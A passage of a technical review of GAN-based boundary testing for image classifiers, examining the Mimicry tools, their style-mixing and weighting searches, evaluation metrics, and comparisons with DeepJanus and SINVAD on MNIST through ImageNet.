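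Mimicry also needs a generator that produces a 5 or a 6 on request. Karras, Aittala and colleagues built one for CIFAR-10 in *Training Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (2020). Their generator learns a vector of 512 numbers for each class and joins it to z before the mapping network computes w, so w encodes both the class and the individual image's appearance. When a tester gives one layer the w of a 6, both kinds of information enter the image at that layer.

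### Why w is easier to edit than z

The random code z has to follow a fixed distribution, usually the normal one, and every likely value has to produce a plausible image. Karras and colleagues illustrate the consequence with a collection of faces that contains no long-haired men. If masculinity and hair length lay along two straight directions in z, some random codes would combine them and produce long-haired men. Training avoids this by bending the directions, so a straight step in z may change several features together. The code w has no prescribed distribution, so the mapping network can leave the region for long-haired men empty and keep the two directions straight.

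Karras and colleagues tested this on faces with two measures, for which lower is better. Path length measures how much the image changes, in perceptual distance, over tiny steps between two codes. Separability measures how well a flat plane can divide the codes of faces with an attribute from those without it, over 40 attributes, and a perfect score is 1. Adding an eight-layer mapping network reduced the generator's path length from 283.5 to 234.0 and its separability from 9.88 to 3.79. The noise inputs also made changes smoother, since adding them alone cut the path length in w from 446.2 to 200.5.

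The separation is only partial. Wu and colleagues scored how far each number in a code affects just one facial attribute, with 1 as the maximum. The score was 0.31 for z, 0.54 for w and 0.75 for individual style numbers. *InterFaceGAN* (2020) reports that age and eyeglasses remained linked in both z and w, so an edit meant to age a face may also add glasses. For this reason, *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (Chen, Weissl and Stocco, 2026) presents a testing tool that changes single style numbers instead of whole layers. A layer swap is much less precise because it replaces all of that layer's style numbers together. Merabishvili and colleagues add that the degree of separation varies between datasets and between classes, which makes layer edits less predictable.

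### What the layers control

Style mixing means making one image from two w codes. In its original form, which *Image Generation Models* (2026) summarises, the layers up to some crossover point use the first code and all later layers use the second. Karras and colleagues also copied ranges of layers from one face into another, and described similar effects for bedrooms:

| Layers | Grid sizes | What the second face supplies | What the layers control in bedrooms |
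|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 4 and 8 | Pose, face shape, general hair style, eyeglasses | Camera viewpoint |
| Middle | 16 and 32 | Smaller facial features, hair style, open or closed eyes | Choice of furniture |
| Fine | 64 to 1,024 | Colours and very small details | Colours and details of materials |

Under this division, a generator of 32 by 32 pixel images has no fine layers. Abdellatif and colleagues number its eight layers from 0 to 7 and instead call 0 to 2 coarse, 3 to 6 middle, and 7 fine. In the 2025 version, *Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing*, they attribute overall shape and perspective to the first three layers, texture and finer structure to the next four, and mainly colour to the rest. Merabishvili and colleagues, who use generators from the same project, end the middle group at layer 5. The names coarse, middle and fine are therefore only a rough guide to how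 a swap will change a small image of a digit.

Mixing also reduces image quality somewhat. Karras and colleagues measured this with the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real images; lower scores are better. A generator trained with one code per image scored 4.42 when generating from one code and 8.22 when mixing two. When 90% of the training images were generated from two codes, the scores were 4.40 and 5.11, so training with mixing prevented most of the loss in quality. Wu and colleagues gave every layer a different random code and found the faces somewhat less natural.

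This matters for CIFAR-10 because Karras and colleagues got their best CIFAR-10 images in 2020 by switching off several features, including training on mixed codes. Abdellatif and colleagues used a ready-made CIFAR-10 generator from that work but do not specify which configuration. If they used the best-scoring one, it was not trained on mixed codes. The quality measurements above were also made on faces, so they do not show how much image quality drops when the two codes belong to different classes.

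### The search step by step

Mimicry 2024 takes a source class, a list of layer combinations and a limit on the number of iterations. Abdellatif and colleagues describe the following search:

1. Generate a random code for the source class, turn it into an image and classify it.
2. If the label is not the source class, discard the image, which is already beyond the boundary, and draw another.
3. Take the class with the second-highest confidence as the target.
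4. Generate a random code for the target class.
5. Replace one combination of layers in the source code with the same layers of the target code, and classify the resulting image.
6. If the label has changed, test whether the new image is similar enough to the source image. If it is, store the two as a pair and stop.
7. Otherwise, keep the best pair so far and try the next combination. After the last combination, return to step 3 and draw a new target code.
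8. When the iterations run out, store the best pair found, even though it failed the similarity test.

In Abdellatif and colleagues' example, the classifier assigns a confidence of 0.4 to the digit 5 and 0.2 to the digit 6, so the target is 6, the class with the second-highest confidence. It assigns 0.1 each to 8 and 9, and 0.05 to each of the other six digits. The ten confidences add up to 1.10, so they cannot be the output of a real softmax, but only their order matters here. Mimicry generates a 6 and replaces style 3 of the 5 with style 3 of the 6, leaving the other seven styles unchanged. The classifier labels the resulting image 6, and Mimicry then compares it with the original 5.

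The search needs the classifier's confidences but not its gradients. A failed attempt does little to guide the next one, because each new target code is drawn at random. In the printed pseudocode, the confidences of the latest mixed image overwrite those of the source image, so a later round may target a different class from the first. The paper does not mention this overwriting, and it may be a notation error.

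Each layer is either swapped or not, so the tool cannot stop partway between the two classes. It also never checks the size of the margin. An accepted image could have a confidence of 0.05 in class 5 and 0.90 in class 6, a margin of −0.85. Abdellatif and colleagues call their results boundary inputs, but in this report's terms they are frontier pairs, and a stored image may lie well beyond the boundary. The 2025 version replaces the swaps with continuous weights.

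### Why only eight combinations

Each of the eight layers can come from either the source or the target, so trying every combination would take 2⁸ = 256 classifications for each target code.

Abdellatif and colleagues first rule out the coarse layers, 0 to 2, because these determine the image's basic form. In their MNIST example, swapping coarse layers changes the digit much more visibly than swapping later ones. Such a change is usually useless for testing, because the classifier's new label is probably correct.

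Leaving these three layers alone reduces the number of combinations to 2⁵ = 32. The authors keep eight of them:

- each of the layers 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 alone
- layers 3 and 4 together
- layers 5 and 6 together
- layers 3, 4, 5 and 6 together

Swapping both layers of a pair keeps matching styles together, as a precaution against odd images. Neighbouring layers may depend on each other, so placing a style from a 6 next to a style from a 5 may produce features that belong to neither digit, which the paper calls hallucinations. The paper does not test the 248 combinations it leaves out, so its results do not show how many pairs this shortlist misses.

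### The similarity rule

A pair passes the similarity test if it meets two conditions. The first uses the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the brightness, contrast and structure of two images and equals 1 if they are identical. It must be above 0.95. The second condition limits the pixel distance between the source image o and the mixed image m:

0 < ‖o − m‖ < 1.2 × ‖o‖

Here ‖o‖ is the square root of the sum of the image's squared pixel values. Abdellatif and colleagues chose both thresholds after a trial with 100 seeds and 1,000 swaps.

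The pixel limit is very loose. If m is completely black, the distance is ‖o‖, so a blank image would pass. Two digits with equal norms and no overlapping strokes are 1.41 × ‖o‖ apart and would fail, but a fairly small overlap would bring them within the limit. The paper's prose describes a different condition, that the norm of the mixed image must be less than 1.2 times that of the source image. Under that condition, even the two non-overlapping digits would pass.

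In practice, the SSIM condition accounts for nearly all rejections. It rejects the blank picture, which has no contrast or structure in common with a digit, and label changes that required a visibly different image. The rule compares only the two images, so it cannot establish whether people still see a 5 in the second one. For example, a short stroke that closes a loop may change the digit while altering few pixels.

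### Four datasets and two kinds of seed

Abdellatif and colleagues tested one classifier on each of four datasets:

| Dataset | Classifier | Parameters | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Convolutional network | 1.2 million | 99.11% |
| FashionMNIST | Ready-made network from earlier work | 1.6 million | 93.58% |
| SVHN, converted to grey | All-convolutional network | 1.2 million | 95.63% |
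| CIFAR-10 | Vision transformer | 86 million | 97.47% |

For each dataset, the researchers generated 2,000 seeds that the classifier labelled correctly, spread evenly over the classes. Two authors independently checked each image's class and kept only the seeds on which they agreed. From these, the researchers took 100 partial-confidence seeds, for which the classifier's confidence was below 1.0, and 100 full-confidence seeds, for which it was exactly 1.0.

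A seed counts as "partial" even if its confidence is 0.999. An exact softmax never reaches 1, but computers round the result, so in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic a confidence of 1.0 means that all the other classes together have less than about one ten-millionth. Abdellatif and colleagues treat seeds with a confidence of 1.0 as the worst case, since they are far from the boundary and have no second choice to guide the search. They do not explain how the tool picks a target when every other confidence is zero.

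The search ran twice on every seed, with a budget of 100 iterations. One run accepted any new label, and the other required the label of the target class. The pseudocode appears to count one iteration per target code, which would allow up to 800 classifications per seed, but the paper also defines the limit as a number of style-mixing operations, which would allow only 100.

These are the numbers of seeds, out of 100, for which the search found a changed label:

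| Dataset | Seeds | Any new label, within the similarity limit | Any new label, outside it | Target label, within the limit | Target label, outside it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Partial confidence | 85 | 13 | 52 | 30 |
| FashionMNIST | Partial confidence | 80 | 19 | 81 | 18 |
| SVHN | Partial confidence | 85 | 15 | 83 | 17 |
| CIFAR-10 | Partial confidence | 70 | 30 | 71 | 29 |
| MNIST | Full confidence | 24 | 40 | 1 | 7 |
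| FashionMNIST | Full confidence | 3 | 74 | 0 | 17 |
| SVHN | Full confidence | 1 | 70 | 0 | 13 |
| CIFAR-10 | Full confidence | 0 | 100 | 0 | 93 |

The paper's text reverses the MNIST results in the table, attributing the 98% success rate to the run that required the target label. The table is more plausible because requiring a particular label should make the search harder.

With partial-confidence seeds, the search nearly always changed the label, and it did so within the similarity limit in 70 to 85% of cases when a change to any label counted. Requiring the target label made almost no difference except on MNIST. The second-highest confidence evidently predicted well where these seeds would cross the boundary.

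Full-confidence seeds rarely produced a similar pair. When any new label counted as a success, 28 of the 400 seeds did, 24 of them on MNIST and none on CIFAR-10. When the tool had to reach the target label, only one of 400 did. The paper reports a success rate of about 55% for full-confidence seeds, but this average includes pairs outside the limit, which make up 414 of the 443 successes. A changed label is much less informative for those pairs, because a large enough change to an image also changes its correct label.

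Targeting also worked poorly for these seeds on three of the datasets. On FashionMNIST, the label changed for 77 seeds when any new label counted, but only 17 seeds reached the target label when the tool required it. The exception was CIFAR-10, where 93 of 100 seeds reached the target, all through large changes to the image.

Abdellatif and colleagues say that similar pairs are scarce because these seeds are farther from the boundary. That is probably the main reason, but the method may also contribute. The tool can only swap whole layers, so if one swap changes too little and the next changes too much, it cannot try anything in between. The experiment does not separate these two explanations.

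### Which layers changed the label

For partial-confidence seeds, the layers in successful swaps varied, but they were often the last two, 6 and 7. For full-confidence seeds, the tool typically had to swap layers 3, 4, 5 and 6 together. Partial-confidence seeds also needed about a fifth as many search iterations as full-confidence seeds on CIFAR-10 and a nineteenth as many on MNIST.

Layer 7 should affect only fine detail. If swapping this layer alone changes the classifier's label from 5 to 6 while the shape of the 5 stays intact, the classifier has probably relied on something that people ignore. A label change after replacing all the middle layers is harder to interpret, because these layers also carry part of the structure that makes a digit a 5 or a 6.

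The frequencies may partly reflect the search order. The paper lists layer 7 first, then 6, and the combination of four layers last. If the tool follows this order and stops at the first acceptable pair, it never tests layer 3 on a seed for which layer 7 succeeded. The counts therefore show which layers were sufficient, but not which ones the classifier is most sensitive to.

### Comparison with DeepJanus

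Abdellatif and colleagues compared their tool, Mimicry, with DeepJanus, which changes the outlines of digits and clothes instead of latent codes. They used the Mimicry setting that accepts any new label. They left out CIFAR-10 because DeepJanus needs each image described as a set of curves, and nobody has such descriptions for photographs. Label coverage is roughly the share of possible wrong labels that the classifier assigned to the misclassified images.

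| Dataset | Mimicry, all pairs | Mimicry, pairs within the similarity limit | DeepJanus, all pairs | Mimicry, label coverage | DeepJanus, label coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 162 | 109 | 63 | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| FashionMNIST | 176 | 83 | 88 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| SVHN | 171 | 86 | 31 | 0.80 | 0.23 |

The paper gives only the totals for Mimicry. These match the sums of Mimicry's results for both kinds of seed, including the pairs that failed the similarity test. For MNIST, the sum is 85 + 13 + 24 + 40 = 162. Without the failed pairs, Mimicry still leads DeepJanus clearly on MNIST and SVHN but falls slightly behind on FashionMNIST. This comparison is still uneven, because the paper does not report how many of the DeepJanus pairs would pass the same test.

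The budgets also differed, with 100 iterations per seed for Mimicry and 1,000 per dataset for DeepJanus. DeepJanus changes a whole population of candidates in each iteration, so an iteration is not the same amount of work in the two tools. Riccio and Tonella used 4,000 iterations with a population of 100 in their own MNIST experiments, so DeepJanus may have had too little time here to perform as well as it can.

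The number of pairs also depends on how each tool stores them. Mimicry keeps up to one pair for every seed, however similar the pairs are. DeepJanus adds a pair to its archive if it differs enough from those already there. Otherwise, DeepJanus compares the new pair with its nearest neighbour in the archive and keeps whichever pair has the more similar members. Riccio and Tonella point out that the tester can obtain more pairs just by lowering the required difference.

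Label coverage is less sensitive to such duplicates, because ten similar pairs that all lead from 5 to 6 reach only one wrong label. By this measure, Mimicry's advantage is large on SVHN, moderate on MNIST and negligible on FashionMNIST. However, the coverage figures include Mimicry's dissimilar pairs, and the paper does not report the similar ones separately.

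## Weighting each layer to reach equal confidence

Mimicry 2024 could only swap whole layers, and it never checked the size of the margin. Weißl and six co-authors, including Abdellatif, published a revision, Mimicry 2025, in *ACM Transactions on Software Engineering and Methodology* in October 2025. It gives every layer an adjustable weight and searches for a single image for which the classifier is equally confident in two classes.

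### One weight per layer

The tool starts with two StyleGAN codes, w₀ for an image of the source class and w_g for an image of the target class. It feeds each layer a mixture of the two:

w′ = k w₀ + (1 − k) w_g

Every layer has its own k between 0 and 1. If some number in the code is 2.0 for the source and −1.0 for the target, a layer with k = 0.7 receives 0.7 × 2.0 + 0.3 × (−1.0) = 1.1. At k = 1 the layer uses only the source's style, and at k = 0 only the target's. Layer swapping is therefore a special case of this formula, and so is latent interpolation if the tester mixes w instead of z. These are invented weights for a generator with eight layers:

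| Method | k for layers 0 to 7 |
|---|---|
| Latent interpolation, 60% source | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 |
| Swapping layers 5 and 6 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1 |
| Mimicry 2025 | 1, 0.9, 1, 0.7, 0.4, 0.8, 0.2, 0.5 |

Equal confidence is only one condition on eight numbers, so many different weightings can meet it, and some may produce a clear image while others produce a smeared one. Bisection avoids choosing among them by moving along a single line. Mimicry 2025 has to choose, but it drops the similarity test of 2024, and neither of its two objectives measures how recognisable the image is or how closely it resembles the seed.

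### The search

Weißl and colleagues describe a search with these steps:

1. Generate a code for the source class, turn it into an image and classify it.
2. Take the class with the second-highest confidence as the target, and generate a code for that class.
3. Draw a population of random weight vectors, each with one weight per layer.
4. Mix the two codes with each weight vector, generate the image and classify it.
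5. Score each weight vector on confidence balance and on novelty.
6. Let an evolutionary optimiser select the better vectors and make new ones from them, then return to step 4.

The optimiser is AGE-MOEA-II, an existing algorithm for problems with one or several objectives. With two objectives, there is often no single best candidate. Suppose lower scores are better and three weight vectors score (0.02, 0.90), (0.10, 0.60) and (0.12, 0.95). The third is worse than the first on both objectives, so the first dominates it and the optimiser can discard it. The first is better than the second on one objective and worse on the other, so both belong to the Pareto front, the set of candidates that no other candidate dominates. AGE-MOEA-II estimates the shape of this front to help decide which candidates to keep when there are too many.

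As in 2024, the search needs no gradients, but each generation now builds on the previous one instead of starting again from a fresh target code.

### Confidence balance

With one target class, the balance score is the difference between the confidences in the source and target classes, divided by their sum:

balance = |source − target| / (source + target)

The general formula can average over several target classes, though the experiments used only one. Weißl and colleagues write that a better-balanced image has a higher score, but their formula gives it a lower one, so the search must minimise the score.

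The score divides the difference between the two confidences by their sum because the two classes should also hold most of the total confidence. A difference of 0.02 gives a score of 0.021 if the confidences add up to 0.94, but 0.05 if they add up to only 0.40. At an exact tie, however, the numerator is zero, so the sum has no effect.

To compare the tools afterwards, the team used a different quantity, the boundary distance. It treats the confidences as a point in space and measures the straight-line distance to the ideal prediction, which is 0.5 for the source, 0.5 for the target and 0 for everything else. The two quantities can disagree sharply, as a calculation from the formulas shows. Take an image with confidences of 0.48, 0.46 and 0.06, source class first:

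- balance = 0.02 / 0.94 = 0.021
- boundary distance = √(0.02² + 0.04² + 0.06²) = 0.07

Now take an image with 0.20 for the source, 0.20 for the target and 0.15 for each of four other classes:

- balance = 0 / 0.40 = 0
- boundary distance = √(2 × 0.30² + 4 × 0.15²) = 0.52

The diffuse prediction gets a perfect balance score, although its boundary distance is seven times that of the concentrated one. Two more predictions put these numbers in proportion:

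| Source | Target | Other classes | Margin | Balance | Boundary distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.021 | 0.07 |
| 0.20 | 0.20 | four at 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0.52 |
| 0.55 | 0.45 | none | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| 1.00 | 0 | none | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.71 |

The diffuse image lies exactly on the decision boundary, but a tester learns very little from it about how the classifier separates a 5 from a 6. The classifier gives no class high confidence, perhaps because the picture shows nothing in particular. Minimising the balance score does not exclude such images, and they can be more extreme when there are more classes. With 1,000 classes, an image could have a confidence of 0.02 for the source, 0.02 for the target and the remaining 0.96 spread evenly over the others. Its balance score would also be zero, but its boundary distance would be 0.68, almost as large as for a seed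 with full confidence.

Using the boundary distance itself as the objective would have penalised these images without extra queries. However, it gives 0.071 to the image with a margin of 0.10 and 0.075 to the image with a margin of 0.02, so it slightly favours the one farther from a tie. The distance combines how evenly the confidence is split with how little of it goes to other classes, and a tester would do better to report the margin and the remaining confidence separately.

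### When the target changes

A rigid target stays the same for the whole search. Weißl and colleagues chose a dynamic one, which can change if the classifier's output suggests that the boundary to another class is closer.

Suppose a seed has confidences of 0.90 in 5, 0.06 in 6 and 0.04 in 9, so the search starts by targeting 6. One of the mixed images then has confidences of 0.50, 0.14 and 0.36. Its balance score is 0.36 / 0.64 = 0.56 against 6 and 0.14 / 0.86 = 0.16 against 9. With a dynamic target, the search can switch to 9, whose confidence is already much closer to that of 5. The team argues that this also helps the search escape local minima, which are weightings that no small change improves even though better ones exist elsewhere.

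A dynamic target can also prevent a false success. An image with confidences of 0.10 for 5, 0.10 for 6 and 0.80 for 9 would get the best possible score, zero, if the target stayed at 6, even though the classifier labels it 9. If the target moves to the strongest rival, 9, the score becomes 0.70 / 0.90 = 0.78.

The tester loses some control over which boundary is tested. Someone who wants to examine the boundary between 5 and 6 may receive an image between 5 and 9. If the second code still comes from a 6 at that point, the search will have approached the 9s by mixing in features of a 6, and the image may look like neither a 5 nor a 9.

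### Novelty of the weights

The other objective rewards weight vectors that differ from those of the previous generation. For a new vector p and n layers, it is:

novelty score = 1 − (distance from p to the nearest old vector) / √n

The search minimises this score too. Dividing the distance by √n keeps the score between 0 and 1, because two vectors of n weights can be at most √n apart. An exact copy of an earlier vector scores 1. With eight layers, a vector that differs from the nearest earlier vector by 0.5 in two weights is 0.71 away from it and scores 0.75. A vector of all zeros scores 0 if the nearest earlier vector is all ones.

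Weißl and colleagues took the novelty objective from DeepJanus and use it to stop the population from crowding around one mediocre solution. They point out that it depends only on the weights, not on the images. Two quite different vectors may produce almost the same picture, for example if they differ only in a layer that controls colour and the generator makes grey digits. The objective also favours extreme weights, because the points farthest apart in a cube are its corners, where every weight is zero or one. It therefore pulls the search back towards the swaps that the weights were meant to replace.

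### Escape, coverage and sharpness

Besides boundary distance, the team used three other measures of success.

The escape ratio is the share of final images for which the source class is no longer among the classifier's two highest-scoring classes. For example, an image that started as a 5 has escaped if its top two classes are now 6 and 9. A lower ratio is better, since an escaped image gives no information about the boundary of the 5s. But the ratio misses changes of target, because an image whose top two classes are 5 and 9 does not count as an escape even if the target was 6. The ratio also doesn't measure closeness to the boundary, so a tool that returned every seed unchanged would score a perfect 0.

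Label coverage is meant to measure how evenly a tool spreads its images over the possible target classes. Weißl and colleagues state that 1 means a uniform spread and 0 means that all images share one target. However, their formula is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance between the observed targets and a uniform distribution. This distance is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, so it is 0, not 1, when the spread is uniform, and higher when it is less even.

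Subtracting the distance from 1 would restore the direction but not the stated range, because the result also depends on how the classes are numbered. With nine possible targets, if every image has the first target, the distance is 8/9 and the coverage is 0.11. If every image has the fifth, the distance is 4/9 and the coverage is 0.56, even though both sets have only one target. The measure is designed for ordered quantities, so it does not suit classes such as "dress" and "sandal", which have no order.

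Even with a sound measure, high coverage may indicate poor control. Weißl and colleagues note that adding noise to images may produce many different labels, and that a 7 has sensible boundaries with 1 and 5 but probably none with 8.

Laplacian variance is meant to separate real changes to an image from blurring. The tester subtracts the final image from the seed, applies a small filter that responds to abrupt changes in brightness, and takes the variance of the result. A common version of the filter multiplies each pixel by 4 and subtracts its four neighbours. Brightening the whole image evenly gives 0, and adding a sharp stroke gives a high value.

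Static also scores well, because this filter multiplies the variance of random, independent pixel changes by 20, and a higher variance gives a better score. Strongly blurring a sharp picture doesn't give a value near zero, because the difference then contains all the edges that the blurring removed. In their discussion, Weißl and colleagues exclude DeepJanus from this comparison because it draws strokes in nearly pure black and white, which inflates the variance.

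### The experiment

Weißl and colleagues used WideResNet-50-2 for every dataset so that architectural differences would not affect the comparison. For ImageNet, they used a pretrained version with 81.6% accuracy. They trained the other classifiers themselves, reaching more than 90% on MNIST, FashionMNIST and SVHN but only 81% on CIFAR-10, where the 2024 classifier had reached 97.47%.

They also trained the StyleGAN2 generators for MNIST, FashionMNIST and SVHN, which had Fréchet inception distances of 0.91, 2.34 and 4.20. For CIFAR-10 and ImageNet they used existing generators, and the one for ImageNet was the larger StyleGAN-XL. On each dataset, each tool had to find 100 boundary images, ten for each of ten classes, using at most 15,000 classifier queries per image, or 1.5 million in total. SINVAD ran on all five datasets, and DeepJanus ran on the three whose images it can represent as curves.

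The team compared boundary distances with a one-tailed Mann–Whitney test, which ranks the images from two tools together and estimates how likely a lead like Mimicry's would be if the tools were equally good. They counted p-values below 0.05 as significant.

| Dataset | Escape ratio, Mimicry | Escape ratio, SINVAD | Escape ratio, DeepJanus | Boundary distance, p against SINVAD | Boundary distance, p against DeepJanus |
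|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.283 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| FashionMNIST | 0 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.005 |
| SVHN | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 5.2 × 10⁻⁹ | 7.7 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| CIFAR-10 | 0 | 0.30 | – | 4.1 × 10⁻³¹ | – |
| ImageNet | 0.07 | 0.59 | – | 1.2 × 10⁻¹¹ | – |

Mimicry's images came closer to an even split in seven of the eight comparisons. On MNIST its advantage over SINVAD is not significant, so the experiment doesn't justify choosing it there for closeness alone. The escape ratios differ more as the datasets get harder. On ImageNet, the source class dropped out of the top two for 59% of SINVAD's images and 7% of Mimicry's.

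The team published the boundary distances as box plots on a logarithmic axis, without averages. The p-values show which method came closer to the boundary but not by how much, since a tiny but consistent difference can produce a very small p-value. Still, Mimicry's lead on this measure suggests that diffuse predictions did not dominate its results, because they would have raised its distances to 0.5 or more.

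Mimicry had significantly better label coverage in three of eight comparisons, against DeepJanus on SVHN and against SINVAD on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. In three others, the one-tailed p-value was 0.986 or higher, which means the ranking strongly favoured SINVAD on MNIST and FashionMNIST, and DeepJanus on MNIST. The paper's conclusion that Mimicry significantly outperforms the baselines in label coverage is therefore too broad, as is the statement by Weißl and colleagues on the project's web page that Mimicry outperforms both tools "across all benchmarks".

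The p-value for label coverage on ImageNet, 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁰, is also implausible. The formula defines coverage over the set of images for each source class, so ten classes give ten values per tool. Even if all ten of Mimicry's values exceeded all ten of SINVAD's, an exact test could not give a p-value below 1 in 184,756. The team may have counted each class's value once for every image, which would make the evidence look much stronger than it is.

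Mimicry scored significantly higher than SINVAD on Laplacian variance for every dataset except FashionMNIST (p = 0.083). DeepJanus scored higher than Mimicry on all three of its datasets, which the authors attribute to DeepJanus's black and white strokes.

### Whether the tools had the same goal

Mimicry searched for equal confidence, and boundary distance measures almost the same thing. The other tools were built for different purposes. SINVAD's published boundary search minimises the distance to the seed's code, so any closeness to equal confidence is a by-product. Riccio and Tonella designed DeepJanus to collect frontier pairs, which can serve their purpose without having nearly equal confidences.

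Weißl and colleagues may have given all three tools the balance score as their objective, but their description of SINVAD mentions "a fitness function" without identifying it. The appendix contains a plot of SINVAD's queries and examples of seeds and final images from each tool, which do not settle the question. Unless SINVAD and DeepJanus also used the balance score, part of Mimicry's lead in boundary distance comes from its objective and would remain even if its generator and optimiser were no better than theirs.

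The methods had the same maximum budget, but SINVAD could stop early. It makes its random changes smaller whenever the search stalls, and stops once they are too small. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, it stopped after the smallest possible number of queries. The team interprets this as a failure to control the images. That may be right, but SINVAD's worst results come from searches that had hardly begun, and larger initial changes or a different stopping rule might have improved them.

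SINVAD and DeepJanus started from randomly chosen dataset images, while Mimicry generated its own. The team used autoencoders published by Kang and colleagues, who ran their ImageNet experiments on images of 32 by 32 pixels. If those autoencoders produced the images for the 128 by 128 pixel comparison, enlargement alone would explain some of the blur in SINVAD's images.

### The same tool with a different objective

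In the HyNeA study, which Weißl also led, Weissl and colleagues gave Mimicry their own tool's objectives, confidence in the target class and closeness to the seed's pixels, to make the comparison fair. The population was 100 weight vectors and the limit 25 generations, or 2,700 queries at most. Eight of the ten ImageNet classes were the same as in 2025, with teddy bear and pizza in place of tench and ostrich. Each row covers 100 attempts:

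| Classifier | Label changed | Escape ratio, 2026 formula | Structural similarity to the seed | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-50 | 82% | 0.52 | 0.21 | 109 |
| EfficientNetV2-M | 95% | 0.12 | 0.21 | 110 |
| ViT-L-16 | 90% | 0.25 | 0.19 | 121 |

The escape ratio, where lower is better, was 0.52 in the 2026 experiment and 0.07 in the 2025 one, but the two experiments counted escapes differently. Weissl and colleagues describe the measure as unchanged, although their 2026 formula counts an escape when the new image's top class is not one of the seed's top two. Suppose the seed's top class is 5 and its second is 6. A final image with 9 first and 5 second counts as an escape in 2026 but not in 2025, while one with 6 first and 9 second counts in 2025 but not in 2026. The 2026 version is the better test of whether a tool reached its target. The smaller budget and the new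 objectives may also have affected the result, so the increase doesn't show that the 2025 ratio was wrong.

Mimicry's low similarity score is more informative. It stayed near 0.2 on a multi-scale version of SSIM, the index that Mimicry 2024 used, even though its objective now penalised changes to the pixels. HyNeA scored between 0.74 and 0.78. Weissl and colleagues attribute Mimicry's low score to its generator and to its method of mixing in a fixed target code, which tends to change the whole picture. The picture may still belong to the seed's class after such a change, but human judges would need to check.

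Mimicry changed the intended attribute in only 1% of cases on CelebA, a collection of face photographs with 40 yes-or-no attributes such as "smiling" and "wearing hat". The classifier has a separate output for each attribute, so no other class gains confidence as "smiling" loses it, and choosing a target by the second-highest confidence makes no sense. Weissl and colleagues attribute Mimicry's excellent escape ratio of 0.01, which here counts unintended changes to other attributes, to how little the tool changed the classifier's output at all.

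### Running time

The 2025 study gives running times for 15,000 queries, in seconds:

| Dataset | Mimicry | SINVAD | DeepJanus |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 79.0 | 3.3 | 3.9 |
| FashionMNIST | 76.6 | 3.4 | 7.9 |
| SVHN | 78.0 | 3.5 | 105.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 81.0 | 4.9 | – |
| ImageNet | 412.6 | 7.8 | – |

Mimicry took between 16 and 53 times as long as SINVAD, and 100 ImageNet images would take it about eleven and a half hours. Mimicry's times hardly vary from one image to the next. It takes longer on ImageNet because the generator there has 158 million parameters instead of about 21 million. DeepJanus ranges from fast to extremely slow, with a standard deviation of 258 seconds on SVHN, because its two ways of altering a curve require particular patterns in the drawing and time is lost when these are missing.

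A full budget is probably unnecessary. Weissl and colleagues cite a convergence study of Mimicry in which most of the improvement came within the first 20 generations. Those generations took 2,100 queries, a seventh of the 2025 limit.

Even 2,100 queries is far more than the dozen that a ten-step bisection between two known images takes. The extra queries are worthwhile only if Mimicry's weightings lead to better boundary images than a single straight line does, for instance more recognisable or more varied ones. Weißl and colleagues did not include bisection among their baselines, so this remains untested.

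### Which layers the search used

Weißl and colleagues plotted the final weights of every layer for each dataset. The weights tended towards the extremes, so most layers took their style largely from one image, which resembled ordinary style mixing. The weights spread out more as the datasets became more complex, except on CIFAR-10.

They then repeated the CIFAR-10 search without the novelty objective. The weights became more evenly distributed, and the search clearly favored certain weights in some layers. This is expected, since the novelty score rewards vectors near the corners of the cube. The extreme weights in the main experiment are therefore at least partly a product of the novelty objective, and they are poor evidence of which features the classifier relies on.

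With novelty included, the search favored low weights for the coarse layers on CIFAR-10. In the printed formula, k is the source's share, so a low weight means the coarse layers took most of their style from the target. The image's overall shape would then come from the target, which Mimicry 2024 avoided by leaving the coarse layers unchanged. If the plots instead show the target's share, the low weights mean the search kept the source's shape. People should still see the source class under the second reading, but not under the first.

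The experiments also don't show how much the continuous weights improved on the 2024 swaps, because Mimicry 2024 was not among the baselines and the main runs used an objective that drives weights towards 0 and 1. A direct test would run both versions from the same seeds with the same number of queries, using the balance score as the 2025 version's only objective.

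## Making the starting images more typical by truncation

Both versions of Mimicry start from random codes, and some random codes produce poor pictures. A smeared 5 that people can barely read makes a poor test, even if the search brings it exactly to the boundary. Truncation pulls a code towards an average code before the generator draws the image, which makes the image more typical. Merabishvili and colleagues, who all also worked on Mimicry 2025, studied whether truncation improves test images. They also used truncation alone, without a second image, to make the label change.

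### The formula and its price

For a StyleGAN code w and the average code w_avg, the truncated code is:

w′ = w_avg + ψ (w − w_avg)

Setting ψ = 1 leaves each code unchanged, and setting ψ = 0 replaces every code with the average. Suppose the number at one position is 0.2 in the average code, 1.4 in one seed's code and −0.8 in another's. At ψ = 0.6, the 1.4 becomes 0.2 + 0.6 × 1.2 = 0.92 and the −0.8 becomes 0.2 + 0.6 × (−1.0) = −0.4. The difference between the two seeds shrinks from 2.2 to 1.32, or 60% of its original size. Differences at every other position, and between every other pair of codes, shrink by the same factor, so the images become more alike.

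Karras and colleagues explain that truncation helps because a generator is trained on few unusual images and so draws them badly. In a face generator, the average code produces a plausible, ordinary face. *Improving Inversion and Generation Diversity in StyleGAN using a Gaussianized Latent Space* (2020) reports that truncation removed nearly all visible faults, such as flower-like patches on the head, from generated faces but also made the faces less varied.

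Truncation usually makes single images look more realistic, but it also reduces variety, and that loss can outweigh the gain in a score that covers the whole collection. In *Sequential training of GANs against GAN-classifiers reveals correlated "knowledge gaps"* (2023), the Fréchet inception distance for faces worsened from about 37 without truncation to about 81 at ψ = 0.5.

### One average for all classes

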